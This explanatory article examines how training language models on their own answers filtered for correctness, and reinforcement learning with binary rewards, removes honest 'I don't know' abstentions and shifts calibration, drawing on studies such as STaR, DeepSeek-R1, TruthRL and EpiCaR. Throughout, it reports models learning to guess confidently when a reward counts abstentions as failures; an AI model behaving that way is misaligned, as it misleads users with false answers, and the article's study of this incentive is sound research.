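# Disappearing abstentions when self-generated training data is filtered for correct answers

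## What is an abstention, and how are models trained on their own filtered answers?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of existing text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Models generate some of the data for this later training. A model answers a large set of questions, an automatic check compares each answer with a known solution, and the answers that pass become training examples. This method has raised scores in mathematics and programming, but it may have a side effect. "I don't know" never passes the check, even when it is honest, so the examples for the next model contain no such answers.

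Suppose the training set contains the question "In which year did Marie Curie win the Nobel Prize in Chemistry?", with 1911 as the reference answer, and a model answers it four times.

| Sampled response | Kind of response | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|
| "She won it in 1911." | correct answer | yes |
| "She won it in 1903." | wrong answer (the year of her physics prize) | no |
| "I think it was 1911, but I'm not certain." | hedged answer | yes |
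| "I don't know." | abstention | no |

The last column is based on a correctness filter, which keeps a response only if its final answer matches a reference or passes a test. For mathematics, *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a function to extract the final answer and counts the response as correct if that answer equals the reference. The filter ignores the rest of the wording. If the third response had named 1903 with the same caution, the filter would have dropped it along with the confident mistake.

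### Abstentions, hedged answers and refusals

An abstention is a response that declines to give a definite answer, either because the model does not know it or because nobody could answer the question as posed. A hedged answer gives an answer but marks it as uncertain, in words or with a stated probability. A safety refusal declines a request, such as one for instructions to make a poison, because it is harmful or forbidden. It can be worded much like an abstention ("I can't answer that"), but the model may know the answer.

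*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of whether models abstain when they should, also excludes safety refusals, but its definition of abstention includes responses that communicate uncertainty or caveats. Some hedged answers therefore count as abstentions in its results. The narrower definition, which leaves out hedged answers, is more useful for training data because hedged answers, unlike abstentions, can pass a correctness filter.

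An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as posed. In an example from Kirichenko and colleagues, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. Other questions in their test rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, leave the user's intention unclear, or have no agreed answer. An unknown question has an answer that this particular model does not know. The Curie question might be unknown to a small model and easy for a larger one.

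Researchers can make unanswerable questions by editing ordinary ones. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with mathematics and science problems by deleting the context and leaving only the final question. Researchers have to identify unknown questions separately for each model, typically by sampling several answers and counting how many are correct. In *AbstentionBench*, models should also abstain on questions about events after their training data ends. These questions fall between the two types because they have answers, but the models could not have learned them.

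### Sample, check, keep, fine-tune, repeat

Self-training means training a model on responses that it generated itself. One round goes like this:

1. The current model answers each training question several times. Developers set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, above zero so that the answers differ. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives 0.7 to 1.0 as common settings, with 10 to 30 or more answers per question.
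2. A program checks every answer, by comparing a number with the reference or by running code against tests.
3. Answers that pass go into the training data, often after the removal of near-duplicates. The others go no further.
4. Developers fine-tune a model on the kept answers, adjusting its weights so that each of those answers becomes more probable, token by token.
5. The new model answers the questions again, and the round restarts.

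*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) describes a variant that ranks the responses and keeps the best one or few. This variant keeps data from every question, including those the model never gets right, which a correctness filter would drop.

The mathematics of the fourth step is short. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, write it as maximising the average of

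r(x, y) · log p(y | x)

where x is the question, y a sampled response, p(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to the response, and r the reward: 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise. This is a binary reward, one value for correct answers and another for everything else, abstentions included. Where r is 0 the whole term vanishes, so fine-tuning neither imitates the response nor directly penalises it.

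Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early form of the loop for reasoning in *STaR*. They gave GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples and had it write a rationale (the reasoning that leads to an answer) for each training question. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on them, and had the fine-tuned model write the next batch, repeating the process until scores stopped rising. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, the final model scored 72.5%, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger that others had fine-tuned to answer directly.

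The loop stalled on questions that the model kept failing, because they supplied no training signal. Zelikman and colleagues addressed this with a method they called rationalization. They put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and had the model write a rationale leading to it. They then left the hint out of the training example, so it read as if the model had found the answer unaided. For a question the model can't answer, rationalization replaces an "I don't know" with a definite answer, whereas filtering only drops it. Singh and colleagues tried rationalization in preliminary experiments and got substantially more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

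The usual name for this procedure, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started with LLaMA models, open models from Meta, that had already been fine-tuned on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. Each model produced 100 solutions per problem. The researchers discarded solutions with wrong answers or wrong calculations and kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. They added these to the human-written solutions and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the combined set. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, an average of 53.3 of the 100 solutions were correct but only 5.25 were distinct, and accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%. The 33-billion-parameter model got 88.7 solutions in 100 right but gained no accuracy, because the solutions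 were too alike to add much.

Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, split the loop into "Grow" and "Improve" steps. A Grow step samples one large batch of outputs. Several Improve steps then fine-tune on the outputs from that batch that meet a score threshold, which rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and higher, with a maximum possible score of 1. They worked on machine translation and scored outputs with a learned reward model instead of checking whether they matched a reference.

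Singh and colleagues simplified ReST to a binary reward and ran it on PaLM 2, a family of Google models, with competition mathematics and programming problems. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is equivalent to one round of their method. Extra rounds helped, but the gains shrank after the first couple. Like Zelikman and colleagues, they fine-tuned the base model anew in every round, so one round could affect the next only through the training data. Gulcehre and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's model.

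### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the same kind of check. An automatic test of the final answer supplies a reward, and the training algorithm updates the model as it goes along instead of first assembling a dataset. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how much reward to expect on a given question. GRPO does without that network: the model answers the same question several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the yardstick. Each response i receives an "advantage",

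A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

and the update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative one less probable, within limits on how far the model may move. The reward is often binary. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for instance, sets it to 1 if the response is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if not.

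With that reward, the four Curie responses score 1, 0, 1 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training therefore pushes down "I don't know" exactly as much as "1903", whereas in the fine-tuning loop a rejected response contributes nothing.

A response's advantage depends on the rewards of the other responses in its group. If one response in sixteen is correct, its advantage is about +3.9 and each of the other fifteen gets about −0.26. If none is correct, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Abstaining on a question that the model never answers correctly is therefore neither reinforced nor discouraged.

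Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another model or of an earlier version of itself, and it selects in the same way whenever those outputs are filtered first. In *Marathoner* (2026), for example, the teacher was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which worked on 53,000 computer tasks through three agent programs. A run earned a reward of 1 if its result passed every unit test, and 0 otherwise. The 40,820 successful runs became the training data for a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B.

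Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call rejection-sampling fine-tuning a standard method for training agents, models that act through software tools over many steps. They point out that it discards a large portion of runs on hard tasks. A run that ends with an honest report of failure would be among those discarded. Their alternative keeps the failed runs in the data but excludes from the training loss the steps that a second model judges to be mistaken. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, this raised the share of resolved tasks by 3.7%, compared with 2.4% for plain filtering.

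### The DeepSeek-R1 recipe

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods for training models on preferences. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-documented exception. DeepSeek trained the model in four stages: fine-tuning on a few thousand curated examples, reinforcement learning using GRPO with groups of 16, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning.

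About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples, mostly mathematics (395,285) and code (211,129), came through a correctness filter. DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from the model produced by the first reinforcement-learning stage and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read. Where a fixed rule could not check the answer, another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-V3, compared the response with the reference. The sample prompt for this judge in *DeepSeek-R1* offers two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", and no label for a response that declines to answer.

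The remaining 200,000 or so examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. For these, DeepSeek reused parts of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. The filter therefore applied to only a little over three quarters of the mixture, and abstentions could still enter through the rest. Safety refusals had a separate training signal, from a reward model that DeepSeek trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe".

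Developers still followed this pattern in 2026. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a model that processes images and text for agents in the physical world, cites DeepSeek's approach and places a rejection-sampling stage between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model draws four responses per question, and the selected ones are used to retrain a clean copy from the end of pre-training. The selection also favours questions whose retained responses agree, to guard against lucky guesses. This is sensible for the quality of the reasoning, but it also tilts the data towards questions the model already answers consistently.

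### Measures of abstention and calibration

Suppose a test has 100 questions, 40 of them unanswerable. A model abstains on 30 questions, 24 of which are unanswerable.

Abstention recall is the share of questions calling for an abstention on which the model abstained, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Abstention precision is the share of the model's abstentions that were called for, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Kirichenko and colleagues compute both but concentrate on recall, because the models they tested generally had high precision. A judge model decides whether each response is an abstention, and its decisions matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

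Over-refusal is abstaining on a question the model could have answered correctly. Six of the 30 abstentions were on answerable questions. If the model gets four of those six right when it has to answer, those four are over-refusals. The model didn't know the answers to the other two, so "I don't know" was the honest response, but those two abstentions lower the precision score just as much.

The other measures need a number for the model's confidence, which may be a percentage it generates as text or a probability computed from its outputs. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right.

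- Expected calibration error sorts answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If ten answers at 90% confidence include six correct ones and ten answers at 50% include five, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the error is 0.15.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. With correct answers at 0.9 and 0.6 and wrong ones at 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer ranks higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.
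- The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is correct and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

A model can score well on one of these measures and poorly on another. For example, a model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% of them right has an expected calibration error of zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. Because its confidence is the same for every answer, it can't be used to decide which questions to leave unanswered.

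## Why does a filter for correct answers remove "I don't know"?

A correctness filter drops every abstention along with the wrong answers. If a question has no correct samples, the filter drops the whole question, so the next model learns nothing from it. These tend to be the questions on which the model had the most reason to abstain.

### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions four times each. The rates are illustrative. On 500 known questions, 90% of the samples are correct, 8% are wrong and 2% are abstentions. On 300 half-known questions the figures are 25%, 45% and 30%, and on 200 unknown questions they are 2%, 38% and 60%. On average, the 4,000 samples divide like this:

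| Kind of question | Questions | Correct samples (kept) | Wrong samples | Abstentions | Questions with no correct sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 500 | 1,800 | 160 | 40 | 0 |
| Half-known | 300 | 300 | 540 | 360 | 95 |
| Unknown | 200 | 16 | 304 | 480 | 184 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,116 | 1,004 | 880 | 279 |

Before filtering, 880 of the 4,000 samples (22%) are abstentions. The filter keeps 2,116 samples, none of which are abstentions. Known questions make up half of the original set and 85% of the filtered set.

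About 600 of the lost abstentions came from questions that drop out of the data entirely. The other 280 or so came from questions that stay in the data with only definite answers, even though the model sometimes abstained on them. The 16 samples kept from unknown questions are lucky guesses. They look just like answers the model knew, and fine-tuning makes them more probable in the same way.

Filtering for correct answers can remove many of the hardest questions from a dataset. *DART-Math* (2024) examined solutions that other researchers had produced by rejection sampling for MATH, a collection of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. The hardest level originally had the most problems, but after filtering, more than half of them had no solution left, and the level supplied only 10.5% of the samples. Researchers also deliberately remove questions that the model fails. *Learning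 from Saturated Data* (2026) uses fine-tuning on correct completions as its baseline. For a second method, which needs a correct and an incorrect answer to compare, it drops every question that the model fails in all eight attempts.

Developers who want to keep hard problems in the data can sample more responses. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives extra attempts to problems that still have no correct response, for instance 2 at first, then 10, then 100. This can work well in mathematics. In the *DART-Math* tests, a model given enough attempts reached the correct final answer on more than 99% of problems. For abstention, however, extra sampling makes the problem worse. At a 2% success rate, 100 attempts produce at least one correct answer 87% of the time, so about 173 of the 200 unknown questions would return to the data with only lucky guesses as answers.

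### What happens over repeated rounds

If fine-tuning reproduced the filtered data exactly, abstentions on those questions would disappear in one round. In practice, training moves a model only part of the way. Let h be the fraction of the distance that it moves towards the filtered data in each round. The filtered data contains no abstentions, so a starting rate a₀ becomes, after t rounds,

a_t = a₀ · (1 − h)^t

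With h = 0.3, the 22% in the example falls to 15.4%, then 10.8%, then 7.5% over three rounds. The formula applies equally to all questions, including those the filter has dropped, so it relies on the model generalising from the questions that remain.

It also assumes that each round starts from the previous round's model. Zelikman and colleagues and Singh and colleagues instead started each round from the base model. Under the same simple assumptions, the abstention rate then drops to (1 − h) times its original value in the first round and stays there, because every round starts again from the base model's rate.

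A more general theory exists for models that learn from selected samples of their own output. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, considered a model that generates K candidates, from which a user picks one. The user picks candidates with a higher reward r more often, in proportion to e^r, and the next model trains on the picks. When K is large, the probability of an output x changes in each round according to

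p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / (average of e^r over the model's outputs)

Each round makes outputs with an above-average value of e^r more common and the rest rarer. After t rounds, each output's starting probability has been multiplied by e^{t·r(x)}, up to a common scale. The resulting distribution is the solution to a standard reinforcement-learning problem in which the model maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point, with the penalty's weight equal to 1/t. Each further round therefore has the same effect as lowering that weight.

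If correct answers get a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the ratio of abstentions to correct answers falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, in every round. If all 4,000 samples in the example form one pool, the abstention share falls from 22% to 11.5%, 5.0% and 2.0% over three rounds. A correctness filter is harsher than this kind of user because it never selects an abstention.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the process converges on the outputs with the highest reward, which keep their original proportions relative to one another, while all other outputs disappear. Their experiments used image generators and small artificial datasets, so they illustrate the theorem but don't measure abstention. In one, the model generated 50,000 images per round and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier recognised as aeroplanes. Within ten rounds, aeroplanes dominated the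 output. In another, they favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the subject. The proportions of the ten subjects still drifted apart because the classifier was more confident about some than others, which suggests that a filter can remove something nobody meant to select against.

Later work reaches the same end point under looser assumptions. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) allows users' preferences to shift towards whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on selected outputs, its mixture of outputs can stay constant only when all the outputs remaining in it earn the same reward, so a mixture of correct answers and lower-scoring abstentions can't stay constant.

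*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a filter closer to a correctness filter, in which a verifier accepts or rejects each generated data point. In the paper's linear regression model, retraining on the accepted points improves the estimate at first, because the verifier adds outside information. In the long run, the estimate converges to the centre of the range the verifier treats as plausible. If the verifier is biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. The verifier's strictness affects how fast the estimate converges, but not the value it converges to. By analogy, a checker that fails every abstention would pull a model towards never abstaining, even while its accuracy was rising, though this is an inference from a much simpler setting.

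Self-training can also weaken a behaviour when no filter is used. In *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) analysed linear models trained repeatedly on their own unselected predictions. Each round removes noise but also some of the signal, and weak patterns fade fastest. With twice as many parameters as data points, a pattern of strength 25 (the variance of the data in its direction) keeps about 68% of its true size after nine rounds, while one of strength 2 keeps less than 2%. If abstaining is a weakly learned behaviour, it might fade in a similar way. Showing that the filter causes the loss therefore requires a comparison model trained on unfiltered answers.

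### Hedged answers and stated confidence

Hedged answers can pass the filter, so their share shrinks over several rounds instead of dropping to zero at once. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are hedged and right 40% of the time, while the other 70% are unhedged and right 90% of the time. Out of 100 answers, the filter keeps 12 hedged and 63 unhedged ones, so the hedged share falls to 16%. If the next model hedges at that rate with the same accuracies, the share falls to 7.8% after the second round and 3.6% after the third. Each round multiplies the ratio of hedged to unhedged answers by the ratio of their accuracies, which is 4/9 here.

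When models hedge sensibly, the filter removes a larger share of their hedged answers than their plain ones, because such models hedge more often on hard questions and get fewer of those right. Adding "I think" to an answer doesn't change whether it matches the reference. If hedged and plain answers to the same question are equally often right, the filter keeps them at the same rate.

The decline from 30% to 3.6% therefore depends on the model learning an overall rate of hedging. Suppose it hedged every answer to the hard questions and none to the easy ones. Every answer to a hard question that passed the filter would still be hedged, so a model that learned this pattern question by question would go on hedging 30% of its answers. Learning question by question would not preserve abstentions, because the filter removes them from every question.

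Confidence stated as a number can go wrong in another way. Suppose that training fits a stated confidence c to the outcome of each answer, 1 for correct and 0 for wrong, by minimising the squared error. If the model is right with probability p on a certain kind of question, the average error over all its answers is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

The derivative with respect to c is 2(c − p), so the error is smallest when the model states the true probability, c = p. After a correctness filter, every remaining answer has an outcome of 1, so the average error becomes (1 − c)², which is smallest at c = 1 whatever the value of p. On the half-known questions in the example, the model gives an answer in 70% of samples and is right in 25% of all samples, so its confidence in those answers should be about 36% (25/70). Its confidence would be 100% if it were fitted only to the kept samples.

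The derivation applies only when training fits confidence to outcomes. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the text of the kept answers, including any percentage in them, so "I'm 50% sure" can survive. High percentages still become more common, because answers that state them pass the filter more often. If half of a model's answers state 90% and half state 50%, and both figures are accurate, the average stated confidence rises from 70% before filtering to about 76% after it.

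In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) call the problem "epistemic signal truncation", meaning that a model trained only on correct reasoning gets no examples of where correct reasoning ends and faulty reasoning begins. Their method still uses only correct solutions to teach problem-solving, but it also trains the model to judge its own solutions, answering "yes" for correct ones and "no" for wrong ones. The confidence score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Because the judging task includes wrong solutions, scoring every solution 100% no longer fits the training data best.

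### The same problem in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning with a binary reward discourages abstention even without removing anything from a dataset. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected reward is p, while the reward for abstaining is 0. Guessing is therefore the better choice whenever it has any chance of being right, even one in a thousand.

In GRPO, as in the Curie example, an abstention scores lower than a correct answer and the same as a wrong one, so it is penalised only when its group contains a correct answer. With the illustrative rates above, that happens on unknown questions in 8% of groups of four and 28% of groups of sixteen. Developers use larger groups to get a steadier training signal, but these groups also penalise abstention on more of the questions that the model mostly can't answer.

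*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with a binary reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, then tested it on four sets of factual questions without retrieved documents. (Using −1 instead of 0 makes no difference to GRPO's advantages, which depend only on relative rewards.) Before this training, the model was right on 32.1% of questions on average, wrong on 53.1%, and abstained on the other 14.8%. Afterwards it was right on 36.7%, wrong on 63.3%, and never abstained. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points, and wrong answers rose by 10.2 points. A ternary reward, with a separate value for abstentions, preserved some abstentions.

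Abstentions and wrong answers earn the same reward, but that alone doesn't explain why wrong answers increased. On any single question, a binary reward makes both less likely and correct answers more likely. The model plausibly learns a general tendency to answer on questions where answering sometimes succeeds, then applies it to questions it has little chance of getting right. Accuracy on the training questions would not reveal this, since wrong guesses and abstentions both count as failures.

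The same study shows how hard it is to identify the questions a model doesn't know. Some of its comparisons counted a question as outside the model's knowledge only if all 256 sampled responses failed. By that standard, a question with a 2% success rate would almost always count as known, so only about one of the 200 unknown questions in the example would qualify for teaching abstention.

### Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading

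The incentive to guess also exists outside training, in the tests developers use to compare models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who wants the highest score should answer every question, even by guessing. The paper argues that false but plausible answers persist partly because most tests of language models are graded this way.

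A "binary" grader gives every response 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. Under such a grader, abstaining never maximises the expected score, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. The grader must give a 1 to some response that isn't an abstention. If there are finitely many plausible responses, at least one of them must therefore have a positive probability of being correct, which gives it a higher expected score than an abstention.

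Suppose the model in the 1,000-question example replaced all 880 abstentions with guesses, and that these were right as often as its other answers to the same kind of question. It would gain about 189 correct answers, raising its accuracy from 52.9% to 57.6%, but it would also add about 691 wrong answers to the original 1,004. A ranking by accuracy would still place the guessing model above the original.

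Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers from 1 to 10. It offered partial credit at most, and under its grading instructions an abstention might still score lower than a fair answer that contained false statements.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four commercial models answered each question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and accuracy fell from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for the other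 two models as well, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy alone would reject it for all four.

Kalai and colleagues point out that developers in effect optimise test scores throughout development, including when they choose training data and algorithms. If a dataset with honest abstentions produces a less accurate model than a dataset without them, developers will tend to choose the second. The filter and the test then reinforce each other, because both count an abstention as a failure.

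The argument only partly explains what a filter does, because it concerns what a model or developer would choose in order to maximise a score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for a general audience, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause false answers. A correctness filter deletes abstentions whether or not anyone is trying to raise a score. Keeping the abstentions would not solve the whole problem, however. Kalai and colleagues also proved that pretraining on error-free text with plenty of abstentions still leaves a model prone to errors about facts that follow no pattern. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to answer at least 20% of questions about birthdays falsely.

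### When abstentions survive

The filter keeps "I don't know" if the checker accepts it as correct. This can happen on an unanswerable question, where "I don't know" can be the reference answer. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) used this kind of reward in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. An abstention received a reward of 1 on a mathematics problem that they had made unanswerable and 0 on an ordinary problem. In most of the models they tested, replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones restored much of the abstention that training had removed. The effect extended to unanswerable factual questions.

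This reward still gives no credit for abstaining when a question has an answer that the model can't recall. The training could therefore teach a model to spot missing information without changing its incentive to guess when, for example, it can't recall a date. Any improvement on such questions would have to come from generalisation.

Abstentions can also survive if some of the training data doesn't go through the filter. If a share m of each round's data comes from outside the filter, and a share b of that outside data is abstentions, then the decay described earlier levels off at m × b instead of zero. In the DeepSeek-R1 recipe, about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples did not go through the correctness filter. If, hypothetically, 4% of those had been abstentions and the same mixture had been used every round, the abstention rate would have settled at about 1%.

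The theory of curated retraining supports mixing in outside data, within limits. Ferbach and colleagues proved that mixing in data from a fixed source keeps the model within a set distance of that source if the curated share stays below 1/K, where K is the number of candidates per pick. With four candidates, the curated share must be less than a quarter of the data. In Wei and colleagues' model of changing preferences, enough outside data leads to a single stable mixture from any starting point. But *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) says that mixing in real data only partly restores diversity, and proposes alternating between conflicting rewards instead. For abstentions, a developer might alternate a filter for correct answers with one that selects honest non-answers.

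Finally, the filter's effect depends on how the model generalises. The filter removes most abstentions by dropping whole questions, so a model fine-tuned on the rest could learn to answer the questions it knows and still abstain on others. One recent result suggests that the tendency to answer spreads. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studied reinforcement learning in which another language model judged the answers. On questions outside the training set, the model kept the overall rate of answering it had learned in training, as well as its habit of abstaining on certain kinds of question. It carried over almost none of the judge's knowledge of which answers were right, and that knowledge corrected only about one answer in a hundred. Twelve rejected answers could be enough to make the model stop answering a whole category of questions, even though it still produced the answers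 when the researchers prevented it from abstaining. If the willingness to answer transfers this much more readily than the knowledge needed to answer well, a filter applied to one set of questions can reduce abstention on questions outside that set.

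## Do repeated rounds of training on correct answers erode a model's sense of what it knows?

A model that never writes "I don't know" may still be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. If so, a developer can prompt it for its confidence and withhold answers that fall below some threshold. The paper on EpiCaR, the method with "yes" and "no" judgements mentioned earlier, includes the most direct test of whether training on correct answers makes this confidence less reliable. After three rounds, calibration was much worse in one case, much better in another, and little changed in most.

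### How EpiCaR works

Yeom and colleagues trained three Llama-3 models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and three Qwen-3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion) on problems from MATH. Their baseline was a plain version of STaR, to which EpiCaR adds the judging task. One round goes like this:

1. The current model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. Each correct solution becomes an example for problem-solving, as in STaR.
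3. Every solution, right or wrong, also becomes an example for judging. The model sees the problem, the solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and the target is "yes" or "no".
4. The researchers shuffle both sets together, fine-tune the model on the mixture, and start the next round from the result.

Suppose a model writes ten solutions to each of 100 problems, and 40% of the solutions are correct. STaR trains on the 400 correct solutions. EpiCaR trains on the same 400 plus 1,000 judgements of whether each solution is correct, 600 of which are "no". EpiCaR does not rebalance the two tasks, so a weak model trains on mostly "no" judgements at first and more "yes" judgements as it improves.

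The researchers measure confidence by asking the same yes-or-no question after each finished answer. They don't count abstentions, and their setup prevents nearly all of them. If the model is about to stop without putting a final answer in a box, the software inserts "So, the answer is" and opens a box for the model to fill. A response that began "I don't know" would therefore usually end in a guess.

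Without the inserted phrase, a sound solution with no boxed answer would count as wrong and teach the model to answer "no" to good reasoning. When the researchers removed the phrase, the accuracy of the EpiCaR-trained Llama-3-8B fell from 14.5% to 2.6%.

### Does STaR make calibration worse?

The results in Yeom and colleagues' tables are less regular than their claim that STaR "consistently incurs a calibration cost". The figures below are expected calibration errors from the January 2026 preprint; they published the conference version in July. GSM8K tests the same models on easier problems that the models hadn't trained on.

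| Model | MATH, before training | MATH, STaR | MATH, EpiCaR | GSM8K, before training | GSM8K, STaR | GSM8K, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.922 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.303 | 0.284 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.329 | 0.338 | 0.223 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.445 | 0.541 | 0.671 |
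| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.364 | 0.099 | 0.132 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.364 |

On MATH, STaR raised the error in three models and lowered it in three. On GSM8K, it raised the error in two, lowered it in three and left one unchanged. The average change over all twelve comparisons was less than 0.001.

Qwen-3-4B had both the largest rise and the largest fall in calibration error, which nearly tripled on MATH and fell by almost three quarters on GSM8K. A general rise in confidence could explain both changes. Before training, the model got 85% of the GSM8K problems right, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of its calibration error of 0.364, and the rest was underconfidence. Higher confidence would correct that underconfidence but increase the error on MATH, where the model was right only 41% of the time.

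The same model also became better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.676 to 0.765 on MATH and from 0.611 to 0.693 on GSM8K. Developers who wanted to withhold doubtful answers would be better off with the STaR-trained model, if they set the threshold on fresh data.

STaR raised the AUROC for four of the six models on MATH and three on GSM8K. On GSM8K it fell for all three Llama models, though by only 0.004 for the largest. The best evidence for a loss comes from MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, where the AUROC fell from 0.551 to 0.523 for Llama and from 0.622 to 0.577 for Qwen. Yeom and colleagues tested only these two 8-billion-parameter models on MBPP.

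The Llama results are weak evidence either way. STaR changed those models' accuracy on MATH by less than 0.2 percentage points, so it may not have changed much else about them.

The tables give results only after the third round, so they can't show whether calibration worsened steadily. The nearest substitute is an experiment that blended the weights of the original and trained models. As the trained model's share rose from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points, Qwen-3-4B's calibration error on MATH rose from 0.093 to 0.102, 0.143, 0.191, 0.240 and finally 0.273. Qwen-3-8B's error stayed between 0.179 and 0.200 across all the blends. Qwen-3-4B's worse calibration therefore looks like a real effect of the training, but not one that every model shares.

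### Where the "yes" and "no" labels help

EpiCaR had a higher AUROC than STaR in all fourteen comparisons across the three test sets. For Qwen-3-8B on MATH, for example, AUROC was 0.797 with EpiCaR, 0.710 with STaR and 0.727 before training. Part of this advantage probably comes from practice, because EpiCaR trains the model on the same kind of question that the researchers use to measure confidence, and STaR does not.

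The better ranking was still useful. With ten solutions per problem and each solution's vote weighted by the model's confidence, the EpiCaR version of Qwen-3-8B got 58.0% of 500 MATH problems right. The STaR version needed thirty solutions per problem to reach the same score.

EpiCaR's largest improvement in calibration error on MATH, from 0.376 to 0.108 for Llama-3-3B, is less impressive than it looks because the trained model solved only 8.6% of the problems. At that accuracy, a model that gave every answer a confidence of zero would have had a calibration error and a Brier score of 0.086, both better than EpiCaR's 0.108 and 0.097. The trained model's AUROC was 0.568, little above chance, so it seems mainly to have learned that it is usually wrong. The gains for Qwen-3-8B are more convincing because they came with a much higher AUROC and a Brier score (0.206) that no constant level of confidence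 could match.

EpiCaR increased calibration error in the smallest models. Yeom and colleagues suggest that a model as weak as Llama-3-1B produces too few correct solutions to learn how they differ from wrong ones. That shortage doesn't explain why the model's confidence stayed so high. About 97% of its judging examples should have had "no" as the target, yet a calibration error of 0.871 at 3.3% accuracy means its average confidence was above 80%.

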